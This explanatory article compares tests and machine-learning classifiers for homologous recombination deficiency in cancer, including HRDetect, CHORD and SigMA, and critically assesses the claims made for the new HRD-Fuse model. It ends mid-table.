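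There is no single agreed cutoff. The pathologist Tricia Numan notes in CAP TODAY's *Clues, questions in HR deficiency testing* (2026) that the key clinical trials have used different ones.

Foundation Medicine's FoundationOne CDx test sequences 324 genes and estimates what percentage of the genome has loss of heterozygosity. The cutoff is 16%. *Comprehensive genomic profiling for homologous recombination deficiency guides PARP inhibitor therapy recommendations* (Inci, Witzel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 178 of these tests on ovarian cancers at the University Hospital Zurich. The median result was 12%, and the middle half of the results ran from 6% to 22%. Many tumors therefore score close to the cutoff, so small differences in the percentage change many results. Four of 22 patients with a harmful BRCA variant had tumors below 16%.

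Doctors in Zurich didn't treat the cutoff as absolute. Two groups of specialists reviewed 33 of the results and disagreed in four cases about whether to give a PARP inhibitor. All four had scores between 10% and 14%. The hospital recommended a PARP inhibitor after 17 of the 22 results below 16%. The result seemed to affect which drug patients received. Among those who had started treatment, eight of ten with a positive result got olaparib, while ten of 14 with a negative result got niraparib.

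Normal tissue in a sample is a particular problem for this measurement because it can hide what the tumor has lost. Foundation Medicine therefore requires tumor cells to make up at least 35% of the sample, which it calculates from the DNA. Four of the 33 Zurich samples were below that threshold. The company withheld three of their scores (0%, 2% and 6%) and reported the fourth (19%) after a review. Without the rule, doctors might have taken the three low scores as evidence of working repair.

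Low-depth sequencing is a cheaper way to look for the same damage. It covers the whole genome and reads each position too few times to detect individual mutations reliably, but the amount of DNA from each region still shows where the tumor has gained or lost copies. Jinga and colleagues, some of whom work for the genetic testing company Genekor, tried this on 24 stored ovarian tumors that already had myChoice results. The two methods agreed on 23, and the other was positive only on the low-depth test. With so few samples, the true rate of agreement could be from about 79% to nearly 100%.

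The low-depth test gives a probability instead of a count, with a cutoff of 0.5. Reference samples with expected genomic instability scores of 54 and 72 all got probabilities between 0.91 and 0.99, and those with an expected score of 31 got about 0.3. The probabilities make results look more clear-cut than the old scores do, but they don't make the damage itself easier to classify.

The main argument for such tests is their lower price. Jinga and colleagues put the cost of myChoice at more than €3,000, while Romania's national health insurance pays about €1,400 for this type of analysis. Among their newly diagnosed patients, BRCA sequencing alone identified 24% as having HRD, and adding their low-depth test raised the total to 47%.

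The Fred Hutch Cancer Center in Seattle announced a newer test, HRDefine, in September 2026. *New assay better predicts treatment for two cancers* (Mapes, 2026) presents it as a clinical test for triple-negative breast cancer and tubo-ovarian cancer, which starts in the ovaries or fallopian tubes. Predicting treatment is a stronger claim than detecting HRD, and establishing it requires results from treated patients because agreement with older tests isn't enough.

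### How often the tests agree

The largest comparison comes from Friends of Cancer Research, a US nonprofit that brought test makers together with the National Cancer Institute. An early analysis compared 13 tests on the same 90 ovarian tumors (Friends of Cancer Research, 2022). One test found HRD in 23% of the tumors and another in 74%, while the median across all 13 tests was 53%. Those two tests must have disagreed on at least 46 of the 90 tumors.

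Friends of Cancer Research's *Analysis of 20 Independently Performed Assays to Measure Homologous Recombination Deficiency* compares the full project's 20 tests in pairs. Some test makers analyzed DNA from the 90 tumors, and some used existing data from another 348 in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection. Positive agreement is the share of tumors positive on one test that are also positive on the other, and negative agreement is the same measure for negative results.

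| Samples | Median positive agreement (middle half of pairs) | Median negative agreement (middle half of pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| DNA from 90 tumors | 83% (70–91%) | 80% (62–91%) |
| Existing data from 348 tumors | 74% (51–89%) | 81% (64–92%) |

Two tests that each picked half of the tumors at random would have about 50% agreement on both measures. The real tests agree much more often, but for a typical pair, about one in six positive results on the 90 tumors would have been negative on the other test. Agreement was no better on the existing data, where differences in how laboratories handled the tissue couldn't have affected the results. This fits the conclusion in Friends of Cancer Research's *The HRD Harmonization Project* that most of the variation comes from the tests, not from the samples or patients.

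In MedPage Today's *Hillary Andrews on the Need to Standardize HRD Assays in Ovarian Cancer*, Andrews, the study's lead author, says the tests agreed more often on positive results for tumors with a BRCA variant and on negative results for tumors with extra copies of CCNE1, a gene whose amplification usually goes with working repair. The disagreements are therefore concentrated in tumors with neither change, where doctors most need a score because these genes don't indicate whether repair works.

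These figures don't show which test is right. Discoveries in Health Policy's *Friends of Cancer Research* (2024) notes that the project didn't measure accuracy because there was no agreed gold standard to compare the tests with. The participants also couldn't agree on how closely the tests' results should match to be acceptable. According to MedPage Today, only two of the many HRD tests have gone through prospective clinical validation, in which researchers plan the evaluation before they know how the patients fare.

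### HRDetect

Davies and colleagues built HRDetect to recognize BRCA loss from a tumor's whole genome. Of the 560 patients in their study, 24 were known to have inherited a harmful BRCA variant, and in 22 of them the tumor had lost the other copy of the gene. The researchers trained a first version on those 22 tumors and 235 others that had few mutations and no sign of BRCA loss.

When they ran this version on the whole set, 90 more tumors had a predicted probability of BRCA loss above 70%, so the researchers looked again for causes they had missed. They found another 33 patients with an inherited variant and a lost second copy, and 22 tumors in which BRCA loss had arisen without an inherited variant, 14 of them through BRCA1 methylation. The program had led them to many of these cases, but it had missed six tumors with BRCA1 loss, probably because only five of its 22 training examples had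 BRCA1 loss. The researchers then trained the final version on all 77 tumors with BRCA loss and 234 without it. One of the original comparison tumors had turned out to have lost BRCA2.

The program started with 21 possible features, including counts of each substitution and rearrangement signature, the proportions of different small insertions and deletions, and a copy-number index. Some tumors have far more mutations than others, so HRDetect first takes the logarithm of each value and then expresses it relative to other tumors:

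$$z = \frac{\ln(x+1) - m}{s}$$

Here $x$ is the original value, and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms in the reference tumors. A $z$ of 0 is average, and a $z$ of 1 is one standard deviation above average. HRDetect multiplies each $z$ by a weight $\beta$, adds the results to a constant $\beta_0$, and converts the total into a probability:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-S}}, \qquad S = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j z_j$$

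This is logistic regression. To choose the weights, Davies and colleagues used a version called the lasso, which minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i S_i - \ln\left(1+e^{S_i}\right)\right] + \lambda\sum_j |\beta_j|$$

For each of the $N$ training tumors, $y_i$ is 1 if it had lost BRCA1 or BRCA2 and 0 if it hadn't. The first part gets smaller as the predictions get closer to these labels. The second part penalizes the size of the weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. A feature that improves the predictions too little to justify its penalty gets a weight of zero. The researchers also ruled out negative weights, so a large number of mutations from an unrelated cause can't count against HRD.

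Six features remained. The table shows their weights and how they would add up for an invented tumor that is one standard deviation above average on three features and average on the others.

| Feature | Weight | Tumor's $z$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microhomology deletions | 2.398 | 1 | 2.398 |
| SBS3 | 1.611 | 1 | 1.611 |
| RS3 (mainly short tandem duplications) | 1.153 | 0 | 0 |
| RS5 (mainly deletions under 100 kilobases) | 0.847 | 1 | 0.847 |
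| Copy-number index | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
| SBS8 | 0.091 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | | | −3.364 |
| Total | | | 1.492 |

The total is about 1.5, so the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1.5}) = 1/(1+0.223) = 0.82$. This is above the cutoff of 0.7, so HRDetect would classify the tumor as having HRD. With an average amount of RS5, the total would fall to 0.645 and the probability to 0.66, just below the cutoff. A tumor that was average on everything would have a probability of 3%.

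The weights match the biology fairly well. Microhomology deletions count most, and SBS8, which also occurs in many repair-proficient tumors, hardly counts. Because the marks add up, a tumor can reach the cutoff without one of them. Davies and colleagues tested tissue from a BRCA1-deficient tumor that had been stored in formalin, a preservative that damages DNA. The damage hid SBS3 completely, but the tumor still scored 0.94.

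HRDetect's AUC was 0.98. At the 0.7 cutoff, its sensitivity was 98.7%, compared with 60% for the copy-number score alone. Davies and colleagues wrote that the result was "unlikely to be bettered". The AUC needs some caution because it came from 371 tumors, 311 of which had also been used to train the model. The comparison tumors were also easy cases, because the researchers had picked them by eye for their quiet genomes. The researchers left 187 tumors out of the calculation because, without methylation data, they couldn't rule out a silenced BRCA1.

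Tests on new tumors are more convincing. HRDetect detected 41 of 42 tumors with proven BRCA loss: six of seven in another 80 breast cancers, all 30 in a set of 73 ovarian cancers, and all five in a set of 96 pancreatic cancers. The false-positive rate is harder to establish. The program also flagged 16 ovarian and six pancreatic tumors without proven BRCA loss, but some of these may have had HRD from another cause, and the researchers had no methylation data for five of the pancreatic tumors.

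HRDetect relies on rearrangements, but it can work without finding every mutation. Davies and colleagues discarded most of the sequencing data from their 560 genomes, reducing the depth from 30–40 readings per position to about ten, and sensitivity was still 86%. When they kept the full depth but used only the exome, sensitivity fell to 46.8%. Retraining the program on exomes raised sensitivity to 73%, but the retrained version also flagged 12 more tumors that hadn't previously looked BRCA-deficient.

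The main limitation is that HRDetect learned its weights from breast cancer alone. *A subset of lung cancer cases shows robust signs*, a study of lung cancer, shows that its scores also depend on which tumors provide the averages. When the researchers scaled the lung tumors together with the original breast tumors, the two squamous lung cancers that had probably lost BRCA2 scored highest, and one of them passed 0.7. When they used only lung tumors as the reference, the scores were generally higher, even though the mutations in each tumor were the same.

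An error in an earlier step can also carry over into the score. *A practical guide for mutational signature analysis in hematological malignancies* describes 30 samples of myeloma, a blood cancer. When the analysis left out SBS3, HRDetect classified none of them as having HRD. When it allowed SBS3 and SBS8, one sample got a high score, although it had neither the microhomology deletions nor the scattered rearrangements usual in HRD. The researchers think this was a false positive caused by wrongly assigning mutations to SBS3, an easy mistake because that signature is so flat.

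### CHORD

CHORD, which Nguyen and colleagues designed for many kinds of cancer, uses 29 mutation counts instead of signatures. It counts six types of substitution, several groups of small insertions and deletions, and structural variants sorted by type and length. It then converts the counts to proportions within each of these three classes, so a tumor doesn't look deficient merely because it has many mutations.

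Unlike HRDetect, CHORD is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. One tree might first divide tumors by whether microhomology deletions make up a large share of their small insertions and deletions, then divide those with a large share by their number of short duplications. Each tree trains on a different random sample of tumors and can use only a random selection of features at each division, so the trees make different mistakes. Combining them gives a more reliable answer than a single tree. A forest can also detect combinations of features that a weighted sum would miss, such as a feature that matters only when another is present. Davies and colleagues had tried adding such combinations to HRDetect's formula, but this didn't improve it.

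CHORD estimates the probabilities of BRCA1-type HRD and BRCA2-type HRD and adds them. The cutoff for the total is 0.5. A tumor with probabilities of 0.35 and 0.25 has a total of 0.60, so CHORD would classify it as having HRD even though neither type is likely on its own.

The training tumors came from the Hartwig Medical Foundation, a Dutch organization that sequences metastatic cancers. Nguyen and colleagues had 3,824 tumors but trained only on the 2,026 whose BRCA status was clear. Of these, 35 had lost BRCA1, 89 had lost BRCA2, and 1,902 had at least one working copy of each gene. Because the groups were so unequal in size, the researchers resampled them during training. Before training the final version, they ran 100 rounds of cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest, and removed tumors that the model didn't classify consistently.

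In cross-validation, CHORD had an AUC of 0.98 and an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.87. Precision is the share of flagged tumors that really have the defect, and recall is another name for sensitivity. The precision-recall area is the harder test here because HRD was rare in the data. If a program found all 124 deficient tumors and wrongly flagged 2% of the 1,902 others, it would produce 38 false alarms, so nearly a quarter of the flagged tumors wouldn't have HRD. The AUC would barely reflect this. Random guessing would give a precision-recall area of only about 0.06, the share of deficient tumors in the set, so 0.87 is still a strong result.

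The program did as well when Nguyen and colleagues tested it on 365 of the breast cancers from the HRDetect study and on 1,172 tumors of many types. In both sets, the AUC was above 0.98 and the precision-recall area was above 0.93. The team also trained versions that each left out one cancer type, then tested each version on the omitted type. The error rates stayed low for most cancers, which suggests that the marks of HRD are similar in different organs.

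On a larger set of 1,526 tumors, CHORD and HRDetect gave the same result for 1,506, or 99%. CHORD alone found HRD in eight tumors, three of which had lost both copies of a BRCA gene. Nguyen and colleagues found no such loss in the tumors that only HRDetect flagged. This slightly favors CHORD, but the numbers are tiny. The close agreement between the programs is more useful, because they use different methods and were trained on different cancers. The researchers also built a version of CHORD that used signatures, and it performed about as well as the original, so the signature step seems unnecessary.

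CHORD uses no copy-number features, so it ignores loss of heterozygosity and the other large changes that hospital tests depend on. Its accuracy suggests that this matters little when the whole-genome data are good. It may matter more in poor samples, where large copy-number changes are often still measurable even when rearrangements are hard to find. CHORD's proportions are unreliable when a tumor has few mutations, so Nguyen and colleagues accept a result only if the tumor has at least 50 small insertions and deletions, and a finding of HRD only if it also has at least 30 structural variants. They exclude tumors with microsatellite instability, a different repair failure that produces huge numbers of small insertions and deletions.

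### SigMA

SigMA is for samples with too few mutations for either program, such as those from gene panels. It compares the sample's few substitutions with those in groups of tumors whose whole genomes have already been sequenced, rather than dividing them among signatures. For each group, it calculates how likely the patient's mutations would be if the tumor belonged to that group. If a type of substitution makes up 20% of the mutations in one group and 2% in another, each substitution of that type in the patient's tumor raises the odds of the first group over the second tenfold. SigMA then combines these likelihoods with other measures of similarity to predict whether SBS3 is present.

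SigMA gets more information out of a small sample, but only from substitutions. It leaves out microhomology deletions, structural variants and copy-number changes, so it depends entirely on a signature that can also occur without most of the other marks of HRD. HRProfiler, by Abbasi and colleagues, is another option for smaller data sets, but it needs at least an exome.

### Whole-genome programs against the instability score

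Fortuno and colleagues compared HRDetect and CHORD with the genomic instability score on the whole genomes of 350 breast tumors. The two programs agreed on 345, finding HRD in 104 and working repair in 241. Their positive agreement, measured the same way as for the hospital tests, was 96% or 99%, depending on which program is the reference. Agreement was easier to reach than between the hospital tests, because both programs used the same sequencing data and the researchers had identified the mutations in every tumor with the same software. One of the five tumors they disagreed on had only eight structural variants, far below CHORD's minimum.

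CHORD also distinguished the two types of HRD well. It classified the tumors as BRCA1-type in all 27 patients with harmful BRCA1 variants, and as BRCA2-type in 17 of the 21 patients with harmful BRCA2 variants. It found no HRD in two of the other four. One of those two tumors had kept its second copy of BRCA2, and the other showed no specific sign of losing it, so the program was probably right and the inherited variant probably hadn't caused the cancer.

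The instability scores had no clear gap between tumors with and without HRD, at 42 or at any other cutoff. The results from the two programs mostly fell well to one side or the other. For HRDetect, this is partly because its formula pushes totals toward the ends of the scale. A total of −3 becomes 0.05 and a total of 3 becomes 0.95, so tumors with totals spread evenly over a much wider range would still seem to form two groups. CHORD doesn't use this formula, so its separation is better evidence that the marks themselves differ.

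Among the 232 patients without a harmful inherited BRCA variant, the score indicated HRD in 77, compared with 38 for HRDetect and 35 for CHORD. Fortuno and colleagues suspect that the score overestimates HRD. The cutoff of 42 comes from ovarian cancer testing and may be too low for breast cancer. But their data can't confirm an overestimate, because they had no methylation results and some of the extra tumors could have had a silenced gene. CHORD's positive results in this group aren't certain either. The researchers found changes affecting the relevant BRCA gene in all 32 tumors that CHORD assigned to a type, but ten of these changes were extra copies, which don't disable a gene.

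A small clinical trial checked for methylation and also used a functional test, which shows whether tumor cells can currently repair DNA. In *Homologous recombination DNA repair deficiency and PARP inhibition activity*, Chopra, Tovey and colleagues (2020) gave patients with untreated triple-negative breast cancer the PARP inhibitor rucaparib for two weeks. They then took a biopsy and looked for clusters of RAD51, which form where homologous recombination is happening. They counted a tumor as deficient if fewer than 20% of the cells preparing to divide had these clusters. In the 18 patients with both results, the deficient tumors had significantly higher HRDetect scores.

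HRDetect was positive in 18 of 26 triple-negative tumors and in one tumor of another type with a known BRCA2 variant. The researchers found a genetic cause or methylation in 14 of these 19, and in none of the eight negative tumors. The copy-number score was positive in more tumors than HRDetect was. The additional tumors had damaged chromosomes but lacked the microhomology deletions and rearrangement signatures, and none had a detectable fault in the repair genes.

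## What does HRD-Fuse do differently?

HRDetect and CHORD both use features that researchers chose in advance. According to NUS, HRD-Fuse does not rely on such "hand-picked markers". It is a multiview model, meaning that it combines several kinds of data about the same case, here four major classes of DNA change, into a single prediction. Pitt's team then fine-tuned the model to predict platinum response, and designed it to show which layers of DNA damage drive each prediction.

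NUS doesn't name the four classes. They are probably single-letter substitutions, small insertions and deletions, structural variants, and copy-number changes, because researchers usually extract these from a whole genome. In *Delineation of the heterogeneity underlying genomic instability in hereditary breast cancers*, for example, researchers obtained these four from the tumors of 129 patients and used a separate kind of sequencing to look at methylation.

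The announcement also leaves out the type of model, the number and kinds of tumors in the training data, and how the team decided which tumors had HRD. It gives no AUC or sensitivity, only a claim that the fine-tuned model is more than twice as accurate as competing tools. General descriptions of these methods can therefore explain NUS's terms, but not which version of each method HRD-Fuse uses.

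HRDetect's six features already cover all four classes, and CHORD's cover every class except copy number, so combining the classes isn't new. Pitt says existing tools rely on "a narrow subset of clues", which is fair if he means that they use little of each class. HRDetect, for instance, takes one or two features from each. Anything new in HRD-Fuse must be in how much of each class it uses and how it combines them.

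### Chosen and learned features

Features chosen by researchers reflect what they already know. CHORD, for example, counts deletions with one matching letter separately from those with longer matches, because deletions with longer matches are better evidence of HRD. CHORD receives only the two totals, so it couldn't find a better dividing point, such as four letters, if one existed.

A model that learns its own features starts from finer data, such as the 96 types of substitution and the 83 types of small insertion and deletion, and learns which combinations are useful. One common tool is the autoencoder, which *The best from both disciplines* (Moser, Moser and Mahnert, 2025) describes as a neural network that compresses data and then tries to rebuild the original. To rebuild 179 counts from, say, ten numbers, the network has to find patterns that recur across many tumors. Signature analysis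 has a similar aim, but an autoencoder isn't limited to adding patterns together. It also needs no labels, so it can learn from tumors whose HRD status is unknown.

This freedom can lead to overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data that don't hold for new tumors. CHORD's training set included only 124 tumors that had lost BRCA1 or BRCA2, fewer than the 179 types of small mutation. A flexible model could easily find some combination of types that happens to separate those 124 tumors from the rest.

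Learned features may not contain much more information either. CHORD performed similarly with signatures and with simple counts, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to both versions relying mostly on microhomology deletions and short duplications. If a few marks hold most of the information about HRD, a model that learns its own features will mostly learn the same ones. Any improvement would have to come from tumors in which those marks are weak or misleading.

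### Combining the views

The simplest way to combine several kinds of data is early fusion, which puts all the features into one table and trains one model on it. By this definition, HRDetect and CHORD are early-fusion models. Moser and colleagues note that the method works best when each kind of data has a similar number of features on a similar scale, because otherwise the largest group can dominate the model. They describe an ovarian cancer blood test whose developers reduced more than 400 measurements of DNA fragment length to two numbers before combining them with protein markers.

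Late fusion trains a separate model on each kind of data and combines only their predictions, either by averaging them or by using another model that learns how much weight to give each. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multimodal integration strategies for clinical application in oncology* that this handles missing data well. If a sample were too poor to show structural variants, the other three models could still make a prediction.

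The drawback of late fusion is that no part of the model processes the details of two mutation classes together. Distinguishing radiation damage from HRD, for example, can require comparing deletions with substitutions. A late-fusion model reduces each class to one score before comparing the scores, so it can detect that they disagree but not which mutations caused the disagreement.

Intermediate fusion is meant to avoid this. A neural network turns each class into an embedding, a short list of numbers that summarizes it, and then combines the embeddings. The whole network trains together, so an error in the final prediction can change how the network summarizes each class. The network can learn relationships between classes, but Zhang and colleagues warn that such models usually have so many adjustable values that they overfit easily.

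None of these methods is best for every task. Moser and colleagues cite a blood test for many cancers in which late fusion was better at telling patients with cancer from healthy people, while early fusion was better at identifying the organ where the cancer had started. *Handling missing modalities in multimodal survival prediction for non-small cell lung cancer* combined microscope slides, CT scans and clinical records to predict which patients would live longer. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, early fusion scored 73.3, late fusion 71.5 and intermediate fusion 74.4. The margins of error were over four points, so the ranking means little. Late fusion scored higher without the clinical records, at 74.0, but that difference is also within the margin of error.

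### A worked example

This example of one kind of late fusion uses invented numbers and isn't HRD-Fuse's own arithmetic. Suppose four separate models each estimate the probability that a tumor has HRD, and the cutoff for a positive result is 0.7. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero when $p$ is 0.5 and positive when $p$ is higher.

| View | Probability | Log-odds |
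|---|---|---|
| Substitutions | 0.55 | 0.201 |
| Small insertions and deletions | 0.65 | 0.619 |
| Structural variants | 0.60 | 0.405 |
| Copy-number changes | 0.65 | 0.619 |
| Sum | | 1.844 |

Each view is below the cutoff, and so is their average of 0.61. But if each provides independent evidence, and HRD was as likely as not beforehand, the right calculation is to add the log-odds and convert the total back into a probability:

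$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.844}} = 0.86$$

Four weak hints in the same direction together make a fairly strong one, so a fused model could in principle detect a tumor that each class alone would miss.

Both assumptions strongly affect the result. Only about 6% of the tumors that Nguyen and colleagues analyzed had HRD, so the odds of HRD before considering the evidence were about 0.064 to 1, not 1 to 1. The evidence in the example multiplies those odds by 6.3, giving 0.41 to 1, or a probability of 0.29.

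The views aren't independent either. When a tumor loses a long stretch of DNA, the same event counts as both a structural variant and a copy-number change. If the structural variants in the example only repeated what the copy-number changes had already shown, the result would be 0.81. If all four views reflected a single piece of evidence, the result should be no higher than 0.65. Some correlation between the marks is harmless, because HRD causes all of them. The sum is too high when the marks are also correlated among tumors with the same HRD status.

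A real late-fusion model therefore multiplies each log-odds by a weight before adding them. Halving all four in the example gives a probability of 0.72, just above the cutoff, and multiplying them by 0.4 gives 0.68, just below it. Because the weights can change the result, the model has to learn them from tumors whose HRD status is known. The four separate models shouldn't have trained on these tumors, because models tend to be overconfident on their training data.

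### Evidence from breast cancer

The best separate evidence on whether combining data helps comes from *Detecting homologous recombination deficiency for breast cancer through integrative analysis* (Zhu, Eason and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained five models on 1,404 breast tumors, giving each model a different combination of data. They counted a tumor as deficient if it had lost both copies of BRCA1 or BRCA2, including through BRCA1 methylation. Many tumors lacked the information for a label, so the researchers used self-training. They trained a random forest on the labeled tumors, used its most confident predictions to label others, and retrained it with those included.

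The simplest model used only the total number of copies of each region and had an AUC of 0.880. The fullest model also used information on which parent's version of a region the tumor had lost, along with signatures of substitutions and of small insertions and deletions, and had an AUC of 0.942. Zhu and colleagues got these figures by scoring each tumor with a model trained on all the others.

They then tested the models on 2,964 breast tumors from Genomics England, a British sequencing program. Of these, 166 had proven BRCA loss and 1,050 counted as unaffected. The rest had no clear label.

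| Method | AUC | BRCA-deficient tumors found (of 166) | False positives (of 1,050) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total copy number only | 0.778 | 98 | 149 |
| Copy number including parental versions | 0.904 | 81 | 17 |
| Substitutions and small insertions and deletions | 0.886 | 108 | 64 |
| All of these combined | 0.930 | 117 | 33 |
| Genomic instability score | 0.940 | 124 | 82 |
| HRDetect | 0.895 | 93 | 22 |
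| CHORD | 0.840 | 87 | 14 |

HRD-Fuse clearly outperformed the other models Zhu and colleagues built, but the genomic instability score alone, which HRD-Fuse uses as an input, had a slightly higher AUC. HRD-Fuse wrongly flagged 49 fewer unaffected tumors than the score did, though it also found seven fewer deficient ones. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.783, compared with 0.752 for the score, a real but modest gain over the best single measure.

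Using more classes doesn't guarantee a better result. HRDetect uses all four but had a lower AUC here than the full model, which doesn't use structural variants. Differences in how laboratories process their sequencing data, a known problem for CHORD, may have lowered HRDetect's AUC. The labels also make the comparison less clear, because a tumor with HRD from another cause would count as a false positive.

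In the tumors where Zhu and colleagues could check, HRDetect's two rearrangement features, which are based on structural variants, correlated with several copy-number features, especially the instability score. Adding structural variants as a fourth view would therefore provide less new information than it might seem to. There is also some reason to doubt that a more sophisticated algorithm would help much, because the results changed only slightly when the researchers replaced the random forest with gradient boosting or logistic regression.

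Combining data types could compensate for poor data of one type. In a set of 175 patients with triple-negative breast cancer who had received chemotherapy, the small mutations came from a panel of only 173 genes, too few to measure signatures well. The model that used only those mutations couldn't predict relapse, but the four models that included copy number could.

Combining other kinds of medical data can also improve predictions. In *Integration of clinical, pathological, radiological, and transcriptomic data improves prediction*, researchers tested several fusion methods for predicting how lung cancer patients would do on immunotherapy. No method was best on every measure, but for each outcome, most methods produced combinations of data that predicted better than the best single type. *Artificial intelligence for triple-negative breast cancer from imaging to multi-omics* cautions that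 such gains can also come from differences between groups of patients, how researchers define the outcome, or leakage, when information about the test cases gets into the training data. To show that fusion itself helps HRD-Fuse, Pitt's team would need to test the full model and versions that lack one or more views on the same new tumors.

### Fine-tuning on platinum response

Researchers can label a tumor as having HRD from its BRCA genes, but they know its response to platinum only if the patient received the drug and someone recorded what happened, so good response data are scarce. Fine-tuning is a way around this. Developers first train a model on a task with plenty of examples, such as recognizing HRD, and then train it further on the smaller set of response data. In this second stage, they often freeze part of the model or change it only in small steps.

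This works because the model builds on what it has already learned. If it already summarizes a genome in ten useful numbers, predicting the response might take only ten new weights and a constant. A couple of hundred patients could be enough to estimate those, though they would be far too few to train a large network from scratch.

Fine-tuning is useful for predicting the response to platinum because that response depends only partly on HRD. Training on real responses lets the model adjust for other influences, such as very active excision repair, if they leave traces in the genome. But some types of cancer respond to platinum more often than others, so the model could also learn to score well by identifying the type of cancer from its mutations. Testing the model among patients with the same type of cancer would show whether it does this.

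Fine-tuning doesn't always help. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested it on a different kind of data, microscope slides, in *Cross-cancer homologous recombination deficiency prediction from whole slide images using transfer learning*. They trained a model to predict HRD in breast cancer, fine-tuned it on other cancers, and compared it with models trained on each cancer from scratch. The labels came from the genomic instability score. In lung adenocarcinoma, fine-tuning raised the AUC from 0.65 to 0.69 in one set of patients and from 0.69 to 0.74 in another. Sarcoma improved slightly, from 0.77 to 0.78. In the other six sets, which included ovarian, stomach and bladder cancer, the fine-tuned models did worse.

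Wang and colleagues conclude that the method helps only when HRD looks similar across the cancers. The starting model also mattered. Before fine-tuning, a model trained on ovarian cancer did no better than guessing on bladder and stomach slides, with AUCs of 0.48 and 0.49.

The DNA marks of HRD seem to vary less between organs than slides do, so HRD-Fuse may have an easier task. It also switches from predicting a defect to predicting a treatment response, which Wang and colleagues didn't try. Their results are still a reason to compare the fine-tuned HRD-Fuse with a simpler model trained directly on the response data.

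### What an explanation can show

NUS says HRD-Fuse isn't a "black box" because it shows which layers of damage drive each prediction. This is easy to do with a model that adds up contributions. In the worked example, small insertions and deletions contribute 0.619 of the total of 1.844, or about a third. HRDetect's formula can be broken down the same way.

Random forests and neural networks have no such sum, so researchers usually change an input and measure how the output changes. Nguyen and colleagues ranked CHORD's features by how much accuracy fell without the information in each one. This ranking describes the program as a whole. To explain a single patient's result, researchers can replace one view with the values of an average tumor and measure how much the probability changes.

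Overlapping views also make it hard to measure how much each view matters. Suppose structural variants and copy-number changes carry the same evidence and the model can use either. Removing one makes no difference, so each appears unimportant, although removing both would change the result. One remedy is the Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding a view over every possible order of adding them. The two views would then share the credit equally, which is a sensible convention but can't show which of them the prediction "really" came from.

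A feature can also matter because it is evidence against HRD. One of the more important features in Zhu and colleagues' models was SBS30, a signature of a failure in base excision repair, which is a different repair system. They suggest that this failure may be incompatible with HRD.

Even a perfect attribution explains only the model's prediction and can't confirm that the tumor has HRD. If radiotherapy had left microhomology deletions in a repair-proficient tumor, a model might wrongly predict HRD, and the attribution might correctly identify the deletions as the reason. That explanation could help a doctor who knew about the radiotherapy discount the result, but it might make the error more convincing to a doctor who didn't.

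In the slide study, Wang and colleagues also mapped which parts of a slide most influenced their model, and these matched the areas that a pathologist had marked as tumor. This is reassuring, because the model could have been relying on irrelevant tissue. But tumors without HRD contain such areas too, so the match doesn't show that the model had detected HRD.

NUS makes the stronger claim that the explanations revealed the biology behind HRD-Fuse's better performance. Attributions can suggest possible biological causes, but confirming them takes experiments, such as the gene deletions in chicken and mouse cells that linked particular marks to particular repair failures.

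### Is it the first?

NUS says no earlier AI model could use whole genomes to predict HRD in "all cancer types". As written, this claim is hard to reconcile with CHORD, which Nguyen and colleagues published in 2020 as a pan-cancer classifier for whole genomes. CHORD is a random forest, which Fortuno and colleagues describe as a machine-learning classifier, and machine learning is normally considered part of AI.

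HRD-Fuse has other predecessors besides CHORD. *Tissue specificity and chromosomal alterations shape divergent immune programs in HRD tumors* notes that pan-cancer methods for whole genomes already existed, and describes a classifier built for exomes so that many more tumors could be analyzed. The ASCO Post's *Whole-Genome Sequencing–Based Classifier Better Predicts Homologous Recombination Deficiency Across Cancer Types* covers another whole-genome classifier. A team led by Weill Cornell Medicine in New York developed it by training an algorithm on tumor genomes, according to LabMedica's *Whole-Genome Sequencing Approach Identifies Cancer Patients Benefitting From PARP-Inhibitor Treatment*.

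The claim could be true if NUS uses "AI" to mean deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. An earlier HRD test, SOPHiA Genetics' GIInger algorithm, applies deep learning to low-depth whole-genome data, but the company developed it for ovarian cancer. Researchers also used it on stomach and esophageal cancers in *Maintenance rucaparib after first-line platinum-based chemotherapy in HER2-negative advanced oesophagogastric adenocarcinoma*, but they treated the analysis as exploratory because no HRD test had been validated for those cancers. HRD-Fuse might be the first deep-learning model designed to find HRD in any cancer from a whole genome, but NUS doesn't state that it uses deep learning.

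"All cancer types" is also open to interpretation. A program can score any tumor, but checking those scores in a particular cancer requires enough tumors of that type with proven HRD. Nguyen and colleagues had too few such tumors from the lung and bile ducts to estimate CHORD's error rates reliably in those cancers. NUS doesn't list the cancers on which Pitt's team tested HRD-Fuse.

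## How many tumors with the defect do current methods miss?

According to NUS, existing whole-genome tools can miss a "substantial proportion" of tumors with HRD, particularly outside breast and ovarian cancer. NUS also says HRD-Fuse's advantage was greatest in cancers "not associated with BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutations", but it gives no numbers for either claim. The phrase about BRCA mutations could mean any tumor without such a mutation, or cancers of organs such as the lung, where BRCA mutations are rarely the cause.

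Tumors with HRD but no BRCA mutation are common, but HRDetect and CHORD already detect many of them from the marks that failed repair leaves in their DNA. HRD seems to be rare outside the ovary, breast, pancreas and prostate. Existing programs are probably most likely to miss cases in these other tumors, where a new program's extra cases are also most likely to be false alarms.

### How common HRD is

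When Nguyen and colleagues ran CHORD on tumors from 5,122 patients, it found HRD in 310, or 6%. Ovarian, breast, prostate and pancreatic cancer accounted for 85% of these cases. The other 15%, about 46 patients, had various other cancers and made up 0.9% of all patients in the study.

The Weill Cornell team used a proprietary classifier from the diagnostics company Isabl to analyze 580 tumor samples from 453 patients, The ASCO Post reports. According to ecancer's *Whole-genome sequencing may optimise PARP inhibitor use* (2026), the team trained the classifier on 305 samples and validated it on 556 other cancers. The Institute of Cancer Research's *UK scientists create most detailed map yet of mutations that drive cancer* (2026) gives rates for breast and ovarian cancer from a British study of nearly 11,000 patients.

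| Cancer | CHORD, primary tumors | CHORD, metastatic tumors | Weill Cornell | British study |
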